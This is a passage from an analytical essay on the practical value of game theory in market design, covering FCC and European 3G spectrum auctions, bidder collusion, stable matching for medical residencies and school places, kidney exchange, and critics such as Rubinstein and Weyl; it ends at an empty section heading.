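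Their comparison of the New Zealand and American sales also cannot separate the effect of testing from the effect of theory. They say that much the same theory was available for both sales, and that practical know-how made the difference. Yet New Zealand's advisers had misapplied Vickrey's proof, so the Americans made better use of theory as well as testing more.

Experimenters also need designs to test. Milgrom's activity rule came from game-theoretic reasoning, and experimenters could then test whether it worked in the laboratory. A version of it also survived in the FCC's later clock auctions, which would be unlikely if its effect had depended entirely on the original package. Alexandrova and Northcott allow that know-how transfers to some extent, noting that the British designers of 2000 learned from the American sales. Their case is strong against anybody who thinks a theorem can go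 straight into practice, but weaker as a reason to deny the models any support.

### Testing package bids

In later work on package bids, experimenters rejected one design and supplied another. In 2004 the FCC asked Jacob Goeree of Caltech and Charles Holt of the University of Virginia to test a package auction it had built. Their *Experimental Design Report* (2005) set out a laboratory comparison between a package design and the FCC's standard auction. According to Nadin, they found that the FCC's package design was too complicated for bidders and did not maximise revenue.

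Goeree and Holt proposed a simpler scheme, hierarchical package bidding. The FCC fixes the packages in advance and arranges them in layers, so that each region belongs to only one package on each layer. A computer can then find the best allocation by comparing the total bid on one layer with the total on the next, instead of searching every combination.

The scheme also helps small bidders coordinate. Suppose twelve regional bids total $0.8 billion and a national bid stands at $1.2 billion. Each regional bidder would like the others to make up the $0.4 billion difference. The software divides it equally and shows each bidder the amount it would need to add, a little over $33 million. A regional bidder can still refuse, but it no longer has to guess its share.

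The FCC used a two-layer version for one block of frequencies in 2008, in a sale that raised $19.6 billion overall. The lead changed only twice between the bid on the national package and the combined bids on the twelve regions. Bidding on the package stopped soon after the total passed the $4.6 billion reserve price, and the regional bids rose to nearly $5 billion. Verizon won the mainland United States and Hawaii. Goeree saw this as bidders working out through the auction how to divide the spectrum. But the package bid lost, so the result doesn't show that allowing package bids improved the allocation.

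### Who turns up to bid

Laboratory tests cannot show who will enter the real auction, because the experimenter chooses the number of bidders. Klemperer thinks entry is what designers most need to get right. He argues that they should worry about attracting entrants and preventing collusion, as any competition authority would, and that ascending auctions can be bad at both.

Suppose a licence is worth 100 to an established operator and 90 to a newcomer, and preparing a bid costs 2. If both firms know this, the newcomer has no reason to enter an ascending auction, because the operator would outbid it and it would lose the 2. The operator then wins at the reserve price. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the newcomer may win if the operator bids too far below 100, so entering may be worthwhile, and the operator has to bid more. The drawback is that the licence sometimes goes to the firm that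 values it less, but without that possibility the newcomer would not enter.

Three European auctions of third-generation (3G) mobile licences in 2000 show how much entry can matter. All three were ascending auctions, and in each, a firm could win at most one licence.

| | Britain | Netherlands | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Existing operators | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Bidders | 13 | 6 | 4, down from 9 |
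| Revenue hoped for | A few billion pounds | Nearly €10 billion | About fifteen times the result |
| Revenue raised | £22.5 billion | Less than €3 billion | About 205 million Swiss francs |

Britain's £22.5 billion was about 2.5 per cent of its national income, according to Guala. Britain raised about €650 per person, the Netherlands €170 and Switzerland €20.

Britain had more licences than existing operators, so at least one newcomer was certain to win, and nine newcomers bid. The Netherlands had five licences and five existing operators. The strongest potential entrants joined forces with those operators instead of bidding against them, and the only newcomer to take part was Versatel, a weak bidder. One of the operators wrote to Versatel threatening to sue for damages if it went on bidding. Versatel soon gave up, and the sale ended.

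Switzerland, like Britain, had one more licence than it had incumbents, but the government allowed firms to form joint bids at the last minute. Alexandrova and Northcott report that nine bidders became four just before the sale. With four bidders for four licences, nobody had a reason to bid above the reserve price, which was very low. The government tried to postpone the sale, but it had not reserved the right to do so, and the bidders took it to court.

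Timing explains part of the difference, since telecommunications shares fell during 2000 and the Swiss sale came last, in December. But falling markets don't explain the Dutch result well, because Germany began its own 3G sale a week after the Dutch one ended and raised almost as much per head as Britain. The comparison involves only a few countries, which differed in more than the number of bidders. It supports the claim that attracting more bidders can be worth billions, but it doesn't show how much of the British revenue came from the design.

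### Bids as messages

Germany lost revenue to collusion in October 1999, when it sold ten blocks of mobile spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction. Each new bid on a block had to be at least 10 per cent higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Raising 18.18 by 10 per cent gives almost exactly 20. Its only serious rival, T-Mobil, took this as a proposal that each should have half the blocks at 20 million. Klemperer quotes a T-Mobil manager as saying there had been no agreement but that the company had "interpreted Mannesman's first bid as an offer". T-Mobil bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and left the others alone. The auction closed after two rounds.

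In the United States, bidders used the last digits of their bids to send signals to rivals. In 1996 the telephone company US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered 378. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences on which McLeod had the highest bid. McLeod understood that it was being punished for bidding in Rochester and withdrew from that market. It then outbid US West in Iowa, so the threat cost US West nothing. In 1997 the FCC moved to fine another company, Mercury PCS, $650,000 for putting similar signals in its bids.

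The FCC responded by making firms choose from a fixed list of bid amounts, but suspicions of collusion continued. In the 2008 sale, it kept the bidders' identities secret until the end. Open bidding had been the theorists' main recommendation, and the FCC now had to make it less open.

Experimenters could fairly say that they had anticipated tactics such as retaliatory bids and jump bids, which are bids well above the required minimum. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, a blog review of an article by the experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith, quotes their remark that such tactics "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments".

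### Is this an argument against theory?

A theorist can reply that game theory also studies entry and collusion. The example of the newcomer who stays away is a small game with an equilibrium, and so is the German auction. Suppose that each German block was worth 30 to either firm. If they split the blocks at 20, each firm earns 10 on each of its five blocks. If one tries to take more, the other can bid prices up toward 30, leaving both with almost no profit. Each firm does best by accepting the split, as long as it expects the other to accept it too. This is demand reduction by two equal firms instead of a large one and a small one. The unusual opening bid only helped them settle on which blocks to take and at what price.

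Klemperer uses game theory to make his own case, so this reply succeeds against anyone who thinks he has shown it to be useless. He is criticizing the more advanced literature, which often takes the number of bidders as given and compares auction formats by revenue. He thinks an elementary model of entry helps a designer more than a refined ranking of formats, because a sale with too few bidders will go badly under most of them.

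The theorist's reply still depends on local knowledge. Game theory explains why two firms might split ten blocks, but somebody has to know that only two serious bidders will appear. The problem in the Swiss auction took even less theory to see. An official could have spotted it by counting the bidders and the licences, and a higher reserve price or a ban on late joint bids would have reduced it.

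The British design depended on both kinds of knowledge. Klemperer designed it with Ken Binmore, a game theorist who also ran experiments and who, according to Alexandrova and Northcott, sees the work as a kind of engineering. The government expected to have room for only four licences, and there were already four operators. Newcomers would have had little reason to enter an ascending auction, so the designers planned a hybrid, in which prices would rise until five bidders remained and those five would then make sealed bids for the four licences. When the government found room for a fifth licence, the designers dropped the sealed stage because a newcomer was now certain to win a licence.

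## Matching markets: doctors, schools and kidneys

Game theorists have also redesigned markets in which prices do not decide who gets what. Hospitals do not auction their training posts to young doctors, cities do not sell places in their public schools, and every country except Iran bans paying a living person for a kidney. People in these markets still compete, and depending on the rules, they may gain by hiding what they want.

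*The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) compares market design to building suspension bridges. In the simplest physics of such a bridge, gravity is the only force and the beams never bend. Engineers start from that physics, but a real bridge also has complications from wind, water, soil and metal, which they study with models and calculations because no formula covers them. In market design, the simple physics corresponds to matching theory, and the complications include married couples who want two jobs in the same city.

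### Stable matching and deferred acceptance

A matching of applicants to hospital posts is stable if nobody would rather have no match than the one they got, and no applicant and hospital would both rather have each other than what the matching gives them. Instability matters because an applicant and a hospital that prefer each other can ignore the result and make their own arrangement. As Roth points out, an applicant who receives an offer from their third-choice hospital needs only two phone calls to find out whether a hospital they prefer would take them.

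In 1962, the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a simple market always has a stable matching. Their proof was a procedure for finding one, called deferred acceptance. Suppose three hospitals have one post each, and the applicants and hospitals submit these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Harbour | Valley |
| Ben | City | Valley | Harbour |
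| Cleo | Harbour | City | Valley |
| City Hospital | Cleo | Ben | Ana |
| Harbour Hospital | Ana | Cleo | Ben |
| Valley Hospital | Ben | Ana | Cleo |

Each applicant starts at the top of their list, and each hospital holds the best application it has received so far without committing itself.

1. Ana and Ben apply to City, and Cleo applies to Harbour. City holds Ben's application and rejects Ana. Harbour holds Cleo's.
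2. Ana applies to Harbour, which prefers her and rejects Cleo.
3. Cleo applies to City, which prefers her and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Valley, which holds his application. Nobody has a rejection left to respond to, so each hospital accepts the applicant it is holding.

Ana gets Harbour, Ben gets Valley and Cleo gets City. Ben would rather have City, but City ranks Cleo higher. Any applicant who would rather have another post has already applied there and lost to somebody the hospital preferred, so the result is stable.

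It is not the best result for the applicants. Ana and Cleo each hold the other's first choice and would both gain by swapping. But City would then have Ana, whom it ranks below Ben, and Ben and City could make their own deal.

With these rankings, the result is the same if the hospitals make the offers instead. But suppose Ben's first choice were Valley and his second City. If the applicants apply, all three get their first choice in one round. If the hospitals make the offers, City picks Cleo, Harbour picks Ana and Valley picks Ben. Each applicant has only one offer, so Ana and Cleo end up with their second choices. Both matchings are stable. Gale and Shapley proved that when applicants apply, each gets the best post they could have in any stable matching, and that the hospitals have the same advantage when they make the offers.

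Ranking the hospitals honestly is always an applicant's best strategy when applicants apply to hospitals, but not always when hospitals make the offers. If Ben's first choice is Valley, Ana can gain by listing only City. Because she has left Harbour off her list, Harbour makes its offer to Cleo, who gives up City for it. City then tries Ben, who refuses, and then Ana, who gets the post. But if Ben's first choice is City, he accepts its offer and Ana gets nothing. Roth proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make honesty the best strategy for both sides.

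### Doctors found the algorithm first

American hospitals began hiring new graduates as interns around 1900 and competed by making offers earlier and earlier. By the 1940s they were appointing students two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about what the student would be good at. In 1945, the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and references until a set date, which stopped offers from moving earlier. Students then held offers while waiting for better ones, and many decided in a rush at the deadline.

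After several years of adjusting the deadlines, the profession set up a national clearing house, now called the National Resident Matching Program. Students and hospitals interviewed each other as before and then submitted rankings. The organisers soon dropped their first algorithm because it gave participants bad incentives, and they introduced a replacement in 1951. The clearing house filled more than 95 per cent of posts into the 1970s.

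In 1984, Roth showed that the 1951 algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers. Gale and Shapley did not publish deferred acceptance until 1962. Roth notes that people in several other markets have independently invented similar algorithms, probably because the steps resemble ordinary hiring without the time pressure.

The medical market is strong evidence that a working market can be built without theory. Its largest gain, an end to the hiring race, came from people who had no theorem. They also had no general account of why their algorithm worked, so designers of other markets could not easily learn from it.

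British medical regions tried several algorithms from the late 1960s. Roth compares their fates:

| British scheme | Produced stable matchings? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (1969), Cardiff | Yes | Lasted |
| Edinburgh (1967), Birmingham, Newcastle, Sheffield | No | Abandoned |
| Cambridge, London Hospital | No | Lasted |

Newcastle multiplied the rank each side gave the other and filled posts in order of the product, lowest first. A hospital and an applicant who ranked each other fourth scored 16, so the hospital could instead be matched with its fifteenth choice if that applicant had ranked it first, for a score of 15.

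The regions differed in more than their algorithms, so John Kagel and Roth compared the Newcastle and Edinburgh algorithms in the laboratory. Twelve paid participants, six as firms and six as workers, could match early at a cost of $1 or $2 each or wait for the final period. In the first ten rounds they had no clearing house, and many matched early. The experimenters then introduced one of the two algorithms in the final period. After ten more rounds, early matching had fallen under Edinburgh's algorithm but not under Newcastle's.

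Utku Ünver later ran a similar experiment with the Cambridge and London Hospital algorithms, and they did no better than Newcastle's. Roth suspects that the two algorithms lasted because each served a single medical school and its teaching hospitals, where there was less room for private deals. The field evidence covers few markets, but together with the experiments it makes a good case that stability helps a clearing house survive.

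### Couples and the 1998 redesign

By the mid-1990s, the American clearing house was in trouble again. Student groups and Public Citizen, a consumer organisation founded by Ralph Nader, argued that the algorithm might favour hospitals and that students might gain by misstating their preferences. In autumn 1995, the board asked Roth to design a new algorithm. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, by Roth and Peranson, describes how they designed it.

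None of the theorems about simple markets applied directly, partly because about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants a year were now in couples. Before 1983, the clearing house placed one partner first and then looked for a job nearby for the other. A couple might get one good job and one poor one in Boston, even though they would have preferred two New York hospitals that were eager to hire them both. Many couples therefore avoided the clearing house. Later rules let them rank pairs of jobs, which Roth compares to package bids in a spectrum auction.

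Couples cause a problem for deferred acceptance. Suppose one hospital is holding a wife's application, and another is holding her husband's after rejecting a single applicant, Dan, to make room for him. The wife's hospital then rejects her for a better applicant. The couple moves on to its next pair of posts, so the husband withdraws, and his hospital regrets rejecting Dan. In a market without couples, no hospital ever regrets a rejection, because it rejects an applicant only when it holds a better one. Roth proved in 1984 that a market with couples may have no stable matching.

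The new algorithm has applicants apply to hospitals and repairs such problems as they arise. It processes single applicants before couples. When a couple's withdrawal leaves a post open, it reconsiders applicants whom that hospital would now accept. In principle it could loop forever, but it always reached a stable matching when Roth and Peranson tested it on the real rankings from earlier years. Changing the order in which it processed applicants altered roughly one match in 10,000.

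They also compared it with an algorithm in which hospitals made the offers, using the rankings from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. The two algorithms gave different posts to between 14 and 21 applicants a year. Over the five years, the choice of algorithm, which students and hospitals had argued over, affected 91 of about 111,000 applicants, or about one in a thousand. Of those 91, 65 preferred the result when applicants applied to hospitals.

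If applicants had already learned to misstate their preferences, their rankings could have hidden a much larger difference in this test. To check, Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everybody's true preferences. When applicants could rank every hospital, with 500 on each side, the choice of algorithm changed the match of more than 90 per cent of applicants. When each applicant ranked only a few hospitals, the difference shrank as the market grew. Real applicants list only places that have interviewed them, usually fewer than 15, so the small difference in the real data was probably genuine.

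The board adopted the new algorithm in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998. Few hospitals objected, since they would lose so little. The redesign made very little difference to who got which job, but it gave students an algorithm they could trust and that handled couples properly.

Roth and Peranson's study of the doctors' match also gives some support to the theory of simple markets. They measured how far the real market departed from the simple model and found that the departure was small. They needed computers to establish this, and Roth calls it unanticipated good luck because no theorem had predicted it. By contrast, Alexandrova and Northcott argued that the success of the spectrum auctions supported none of the separate auction models.

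### School places in New York and Boston

New York's high schools had no successful matching algorithm to build on. Before 2003, students applied to a list of schools and received decisions over three rounds. According to the American Economic Association's *Making admissions more efficient* (2018), schools could see how students had ranked them, which encouraged students to rank strategically. Some students received offers from every school they applied to, while others received none.

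In 2003, New York City adopted deferred acceptance, in which students apply to schools and each student receives at most one offer. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth report in *The New York City High School Match* that in the first year, about 3,000 of more than 90,000 students had to go to a school they had not listed, a tenth of the previous year's number.

The old procedure was so bad that almost any central system might have improved on it. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, used students' rankings to estimate how much they valued each school. They compared the new system with sending everybody to a neighbourhood school and with the assignment that maximises students' total satisfaction. The new system achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement between the two. Most of the benefit came from coordinating offers, and further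 changes to the algorithm mattered much less. The students who gained most were those the old system would probably have placed in a school they had not chosen.

A capable official could have thought of coordinating offers without a theorist's help, but a central office also needs reliable rankings. Deferred acceptance gives students a reason to rank honestly, although some still do not. New York weakened that reason by limiting lists to 12 choices, because a student who expects 12 popular schools to reject them has to use one place on the list for a safer school.

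The share of students who get their first choice has barely changed since. In 2009, 44,012 of 86,000 students got their first choice, and 7,455 matched with none of their choices and had to submit a new list, according to *nyc high school match* (2009), a post on the blog Market Designer. In 2023, nearly half of about 73,000 applicants got their first choice, about 75 per cent got one of their top three, and about 95 per cent got a school on their list, according to Chalkbeat's *Match day* (2024). An algorithm can't create more places at popular schools. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters (2026), in *Who Gets What in Education*, estimate that even a system that sent New York students to the schools that suited them best would bring only modest gains in achievement.

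Boston already had a central algorithm, but it could hurt families who ranked schools honestly. Each school gave its places first to students who had ranked it first, and those places were final. A family that put a very popular school first and was rejected could find its second choice already full. Many families therefore did better to put a safer school first, and some parents shared advice on how to do so. In 2005, Boston's school committee voted to switch to deferred acceptance, under which a student rejected by their first choice has the same chance at their second as if they had ranked it first. The case for this change rested on incentives and fairness, so its benefits are harder to measure than New York's.

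Stability is also less obviously desirable in schools than in hospitals. In the three-hospital example, Ana and Cleo could not swap because City preferred Ben to Ana. If City were a school and ranked Ben higher only because he lived nearby, preventing the swap would be harder to justify. New Orleans once used an algorithm that gave up stability.

### Kidney exchange

Many people with kidney failure have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney that their body would reject. Suppose a man with blood type B wants to donate to his wife, who has type A, and a woman with type A wants to donate to her brother, who has type B. Neither donation would work, but the two pairs can exchange kidneys. No money changes hands, so the exchange does not violate the ban on paying for kidneys.

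Garg, Habbouche and colleagues (2025), in *Practical and ethical considerations in kidney paired donation*, date the first American kidney exchange to 1999. As with the residency match, doctors began before economists offered a design. Researchers have studied exchange as an optimisation problem since 2004, and the theory is most useful when many pairs take part. If pair 1 can exchange with pair 2 or pair 3, and pair 2 can also exchange with pair 4, a doctor who notices that pairs 1 and 2 are compatible can arrange two transplants. A program that searches the whole pool will match 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, for four transplants.

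Exchanges accounted for nearly 20 per cent of American transplants from living donors in 2021 and 2022. Lentine, Smith and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that the share was 23.4 per cent in 2024, or about 1,500 of 6,419 transplants. Patients who received kidneys through exchanges had more often developed antibodies that would attack most donors' kidneys. Among patients aged 18 to 34, 89.9 per cent of kidneys from living donors still worked after five years, compared with 82.5 per cent of those from deceased donors.

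Some of the 1,500 transplants may have replaced donations that would have happened anyway, since the total from living donors peaked at 6,867 in 2019 and was still lower in 2024, even though the share from exchanges had risen. The totals also don't show how many exchanges doctors would have arranged without economists. UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) reports 6,521 transplants from living donors in 2025, with more than 90,000 people still waiting for a kidney.

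### Who gained from the theory

Most of the gains in these markets were shared. In a kidney exchange, the patient in each pair gets a working kidney, and people waiting for a deceased donor's kidney face less competition. In New York, when a student who had held five offers took only one, four places opened up for others. The designers earned no revenue for themselves or the city, and the advantage they created was better matches.

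Participants competed with one another, but the reforms reduced what they could gain from strategy. Under Boston's old rules, families who used local knowledge of which schools filled up first had an advantage over families who ranked schools honestly. The reform removed that advantage. In the residency match, Roth and Peranson estimated that only about one applicant in a thousand could have gained by submitting a different list, and nobody could tell in advance who that would be. An applicant who had mastered matching theory would have ranked hospitals honestly, and so would have done no better than one who followed the official advice.

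## The case that theory mattered little or served the bidders

Most accounts of the 1994 auctions come from people who helped to design them, most of whom worked for companies that planned to bid. Some sceptics conclude from this that game theory has no practical use, others that it worked well for the companies that paid for it, and others, more mildly, that theorists contributed something but took too much credit. The first two conclusions conflict, because a company that made a fortune from a theorist's advice would be strong evidence that theory gives a strategic advantage.

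### Who paid the economists

Milgrom himself gives some support to the milder claim. Slashdot's *Winning Bid*, which excerpts a Financial Times article by Tim Harford, quotes him as saying in 2007 that the theory of the time "had only a little bit to do with the problems that they actually faced".

*A tale of two auctions* (2008), by the historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah, is a fuller attack. It criticises economists who say they can redesign markets to serve almost any public goal and who cite the spectrum auctions as proof. Nik-Khah argues that they have drawn inconsistent lessons from those auctions, and he blames the published accounts, which are mostly first-hand, boastful and full of omissions. His work with Philip Mirowski, another historian of economics, gives the central role to the telephone companies that employed the theorists.

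Accounts of the auction differ on what to credit and how much it raised. McAfee and colleagues credit modern game theory, while Plott gives much more weight to his laboratory trials. According to Mihir Sharma's column *This Nobel-winning idea has failed India*, the US National Science Foundation cited $7 billion from the auction to justify its funding of game theorists, while the Swedish Academy put the figure at $20 billion.

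Besides Milgrom, Wilson and McAfee, the major bidders hired Barry Nalebuff, Peter Cramton, David Salant and Rob Gertner. All seven wrote comments to the FCC on the auction rules and then advised their clients on how to bid. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 1994 that nearly all the prospective bidders in the coming sale had hired game theorists.

McAfee and colleagues reply that academics were generally unwilling to defend a client's goals when they conflicted with the public interest. They do give one example of a company lobbying for itself. MCI, the only major telephone company without any spectrum, wanted the FCC to sell a single national licence. Ownership limits stopped the other companies from buying in areas where they already had licences, so they would have had to sell those holdings before bidding for it, and MCI would have faced few rivals.

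A client can benefit from biased advice to the FCC even if its consultant is honest. Suppose an economist thinks of ten improvements to the rules, of which five would help the client and five would hurt it. If the client files only the five that help, every argument the FCC receives may be sound, but the selection is biased. Rivals correct some of this bias by filing the arguments the client left out, but they have no reason to do so where all bidders want the same thing, such as a low reserve price.

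However, the theorists' main recommendation, open bidding, went against the bidders' shared interest in low prices. Milgrom and Weber's result predicted that open bidding would raise prices, yet the bidders' own consultants argued for it. But open bidding also helped bidders signal to each other, and McAfee and colleagues say that nobody expected organised conspiracy to be a problem. The evidence on hiring therefore shows that clients shaped the debate, but not that they got rules that favoured them as a group.

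If every bidder hires a theorist, none gains much over the others, but all can still gain at the seller's expense. In the two-bidder example, both bidders did this by learning to bid half their values.

### Small firms and the 1993 law

The auctions missed one of their public aims. The 1993 law directed the FCC to spread licences among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses, rural telephone companies, and firms owned by women or members of minority groups. The FCC set some licences aside for such firms and let them pay in instalments. NextWave, a new company, bid about $4.7 billion for a set of these licences in 1996 and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. Much of the spectrum then went unused, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel the licences.

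Game theory explains this failure quite well. Suppose a firm bids 100 for a licence and pays 10 upfront. If the licence turns out to be worth 140, the firm pays the rest and gains 40. If it turns out to be worth 60, the firm can default and lose 10 instead of 40. A firm on these terms can afford to bid more than the licence is worth on average, so the firms most willing to gamble tend to win.

McAfee and McMillan argued in 1988 for giving favoured bidders a discount instead of reserving licences for them. With a 25 per cent discount, a small firm that bids 100 pays 75, and it still has to beat the large firms. The FCC used discounts as well as set-asides and instalments. The theorists can fairly say that the credit terms caused the damage. But when they call the auctions a great success, they leave out part of what Congress asked for. Nik-Khah makes a similar complaint.

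### Rubinstein's fables

Ariel Rubinstein, a prominent game theorist at Tel Aviv University and New York University, denies that his field produces useful advice. He told Sophie Roell in *The best books on Game Theory* that he had never seen a game theorist give theory-based advice that was better than a layman's. He also said that people were wrong to describe the 1994 auction as a triumph of game theory.

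He thinks of models as fables. A good fable can help people see a situation differently, but it cannot tell them what to do tomorrow, because it leaves out most of the details that matter in real life. He compares game theory to logic, which clarifies what a valid argument is without making anybody a better judge. He also thinks people confuse the theory with the theorists, some of whom are clever and practical and would give good advice without it.

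Rubinstein's *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (2026) illustrates the danger with a parody of a Chekhov story. An employer owes his governess 40 rubles and has 17 pretexts, each for deducting one ruble. Each time, she can accept the deduction or refuse and lose her job. Her departure would cost her the equivalent of 8.5 rubles and him 100.

The employer works backwards. If eight pretexts remain, she will give in to all of them, since losing 8 rubles is better than losing 8.5. If nine remain, she will refuse, because giving in would cost her 9. He should therefore stop when nine remain, which lets him take 8 rubles safely. When he asks for the first ruble, she refuses and leaves with a suitcase she has already packed.

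The employer's arithmetic is right, but he wrongly assumes that the governess cares only about money and reasons exactly as he does. A bidder in a first-price auction takes a similar risk, because the best bid depends on what the rivals do. Designers can remove that risk by choosing a strategy-proof mechanism, such as a second-price auction with private values. Rubinstein's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that theory gives bidders an advantage than against the claim that it gives designers one. Still, Plott's students stayed in the bidding too long, which shows that people do not always follow even the safe strategy.

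*Economic theory that actually works* (2012), a blog reply to Rubinstein, offers auction theory as the counterexample. It is hard to test whether clever people would have done as well without the theory. Doctors built a stable matching algorithm in 1951 without a theorem, which supports Rubinstein. But Roth's proof that no stable procedure can make honesty the best strategy for both sides gave later designers a practical reason to stop looking for one, which a layman could not have provided.

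Rubinstein also quotes Alvin Roth and Robert Wilson, who wrote in 2019 that mathematical models play a "less heroic" role in market design than in the theoretical literature, because a workable design also takes investigation, communication and persuasion. Their remark lends support to the view that theorists have overstated their part, but not to Rubinstein's stronger view that the theory cannot help at all.

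### Weyl and the sale of the television channels

The best evidence for the claim that theory served private interests is the incentive auction of 2016–17, in which the FCC bought out television stations and sold their frequencies to mobile companies. Glen Weyl, a Microsoft economist who had belonged to the market design community and still admires Vickrey's ideas, made this case in *How Market Design Economists Helped to Engineer a Mass Privatization* (2020).

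Weyl's first complaint is about ownership. Broadcasters held temporary licences, which the FCC had routinely renewed cheaply and with little scrutiny. He says the FCC could have let the licences expire and then sold or given away the frequencies. Congress instead recognised the broadcasters' claims in 2012. A station could sell its rights or move to an equally good channel, and the public paid for frequencies that he thinks it already owned.

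Milgrom (2020), in *The Market Design Community and the Broadcast Incentive Auction*, replied that broadcasters had invested in equipment, programmes and audiences, and would have fought any such attempt in court while demand for mobile data was doubling every year. He added that Congress had made the decision and that he had done nothing to promote the law. SHINE's *On the power of market design for policymakers*, a commentary from his company, says that the company advised both Congress and the FCC on the changes that led to the auction. Advising Congress is not the same as promoting a law, but this account gives the company's economists a larger part than his reply suggests. Still, a legislature can give away public property without help from auction theory, so this complaint concerns the law more than the design.

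Weyl also objects to the auction's rules, which were strategy-proof only for an owner with a single station. Before the auction, three private equity groups bought stations in patterns that he thinks gave them the power to hold up the sale. Suppose three stations interfere with one another, only one channel remains, and the FCC's offers start at 100. One firm owns stations worth 30 and 40, and somebody else owns a station worth 50. If everyone bids honestly, the station worth 50 leaves when the offers fall below 50 and takes the channel. The FCC then buys the other two for 50 each, and the firm gains 30.

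If the firm instead withdraws its station worth 40 at the start, that station takes the channel. No channel is left for the other two, so their offers stay at 100. The firm sells its station worth 30 for 100, gains 70 and keeps its other station. The FCC pays 200 instead of 100, and it buys a station worth 50 when it could have bought one worth 40.

According to Weyl, one of the private equity groups had hired Peter Cramton, who had also advised a bidder in 1994. Cramton worked with a coalition of broadcasters to oppose rules that would have limited the power of owners with several stations. Milgrom's company, Auctionomics, had proposed such a rule, called dynamic reserve prices. Milgrom agrees that it was dropped because of pressure from the hedge funds and others. He adds that the same investors tried and failed to remove another of his rules, which lowered the offers to stations with small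 audiences. Stefano Feltri, another critic of the auction, said that he and Weyl had not alleged illegal conduct. He was concerned that scholars worked together academically while advising opposite sides. Milgrom answered that the FCC published summaries of every conversation between his company and interested parties.

The two sides agree on many of the facts and disagree mostly about scale. Milgrom cites an estimate that the investors made about $100 million by withholding stations, out of hundreds of millions in total payments to them. He compares this with tens of billions of dollars in net value to the public. If the net value was $20 billion, the investors' gain from withholding was 0.5 per cent of that.

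That comparison favors the auction, because the $20 billion measures the benefit of moving the spectrum by any method, while Weyl was comparing the auction with another way of moving it. Milgrom's better argument is that without the auction, an official would have had to decide how much spectrum to move, which stations to close and what to pay them, and that the hearings would have been slow. He compares fitting the remaining stations into fewer channels to solving a Sudoku with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

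It is less clear whether the investors' bidding affected the amount of spectrum cleared. The auction cleared 84 MHz, short of its initial target of 126 MHz. Milgrom says the market set this quantity and the investors' bidding did not change it. In a second reply, Weyl asked how Milgrom could know this if owners were withholding stations to raise prices. In the three-station example, withholding doubles the cost of clearing the channels, so a sale that would have gone ahead at 100 could fail at 200. Weyl accepts that weak demand from mobile companies could also explain the shortfall.

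Weyl also asked whether allocating spectrum is more like launching a missile or zoning a city. He thinks experts should take charge only where people agree on the goal and can check the result. The dispute over dynamic reserve prices falls between the two cases. Few members of the public had reason to follow what looked like a technical detail. But it moved a great deal of money, and the owners who stood to lose had hired an auction theorist. Both sides had expert advice, and the owners got part of what they wanted.

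A 2020 New Statesman essay criticizes Milgrom and Wilson for designing markets for private clients instead of advising governments in the public interest. The incentive auction does not fit this criticism well, because Milgrom worked for the government and the investors opposed him. It is better evidence that either side can hire theorists for their knowledge.

### Is revenue the right measure?

Critics of telecoms policy in Europe and India make a different objection, that governments judge an auction by its revenue. McAfee and colleagues treat revenue as a sign of an efficient result, and also value it because it lets the government reduce taxes that distort the economy. The critics answer that operators would otherwise spend the money on networks, or that customers end up paying it.

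Economists usually reply that a licence fee is a sunk cost. If a monthly price of £20 earns an operator the most profit, that price is still the most profitable after the operator has paid £5 billion for its licence. The reply is weaker if the fee leaves the operator so deep in debt that it cannot borrow to build its network, or drives it out of the market.

It also fails if the government restricts supply to raise the price. Suppose operators would pay 2 each for five licences but 4 each for three, because they expect less competition. The government earns 12 from selling three licences and 10 from selling five, but selling three leaves customers with fewer operators to choose from. India made a related mistake in October 2016, when it set reserve prices so high that operators bought only about 40 per cent of the spectrum on offer.

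Low revenue can also mislead. Most of the money that the Dutch government failed to raise in its 3G sale stayed with the operators. Consumers may have lost more from the absence of a new competitor, which revenue does not measure. These objections concern the seller's choice of goal, and theory can serve efficiency as well as revenue.

### Proposals that did not get through

Governments do not always adopt well-supported designs when some parties would lose from them. Dynamic reserve prices are one example, and the licences proposed in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, 2017) are another. These licences would shrink by a fixed share each year, and the holder would have to buy that share back to keep the whole. A holder with a poor use for the spectrum would then have a reason to give it up, while one with a good use could keep it long enough to recover its investment.

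The FCC had planned three-year licences for the band, but after the industry petitioned for changes, it adopted ten-year renewable licences in 2018, much as the large mobile companies had asked. This fits the view that interests decide which theories governments use, although a cautious regulator might have rejected an untried type of licence as too risky even without industry pressure.

The US Department of the Interior's method of selling offshore oil tracts is harder to explain by lobbying alone. The department sells as many as 150 tracts at a time by sealed bid, a method McAfee and colleagues call flawed. They blame bureaucratic caution, because officials who replace a method that works moderately well risk their careers if the new one fails. They think the FCC was free to try a new design in 1994 because it had no existing auction to protect. But sealed bids make collusion harder and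 can attract weaker bidders, so the department may have good reasons to keep them.

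## What theory was worth to a bidder: SpectrumCo in 2006

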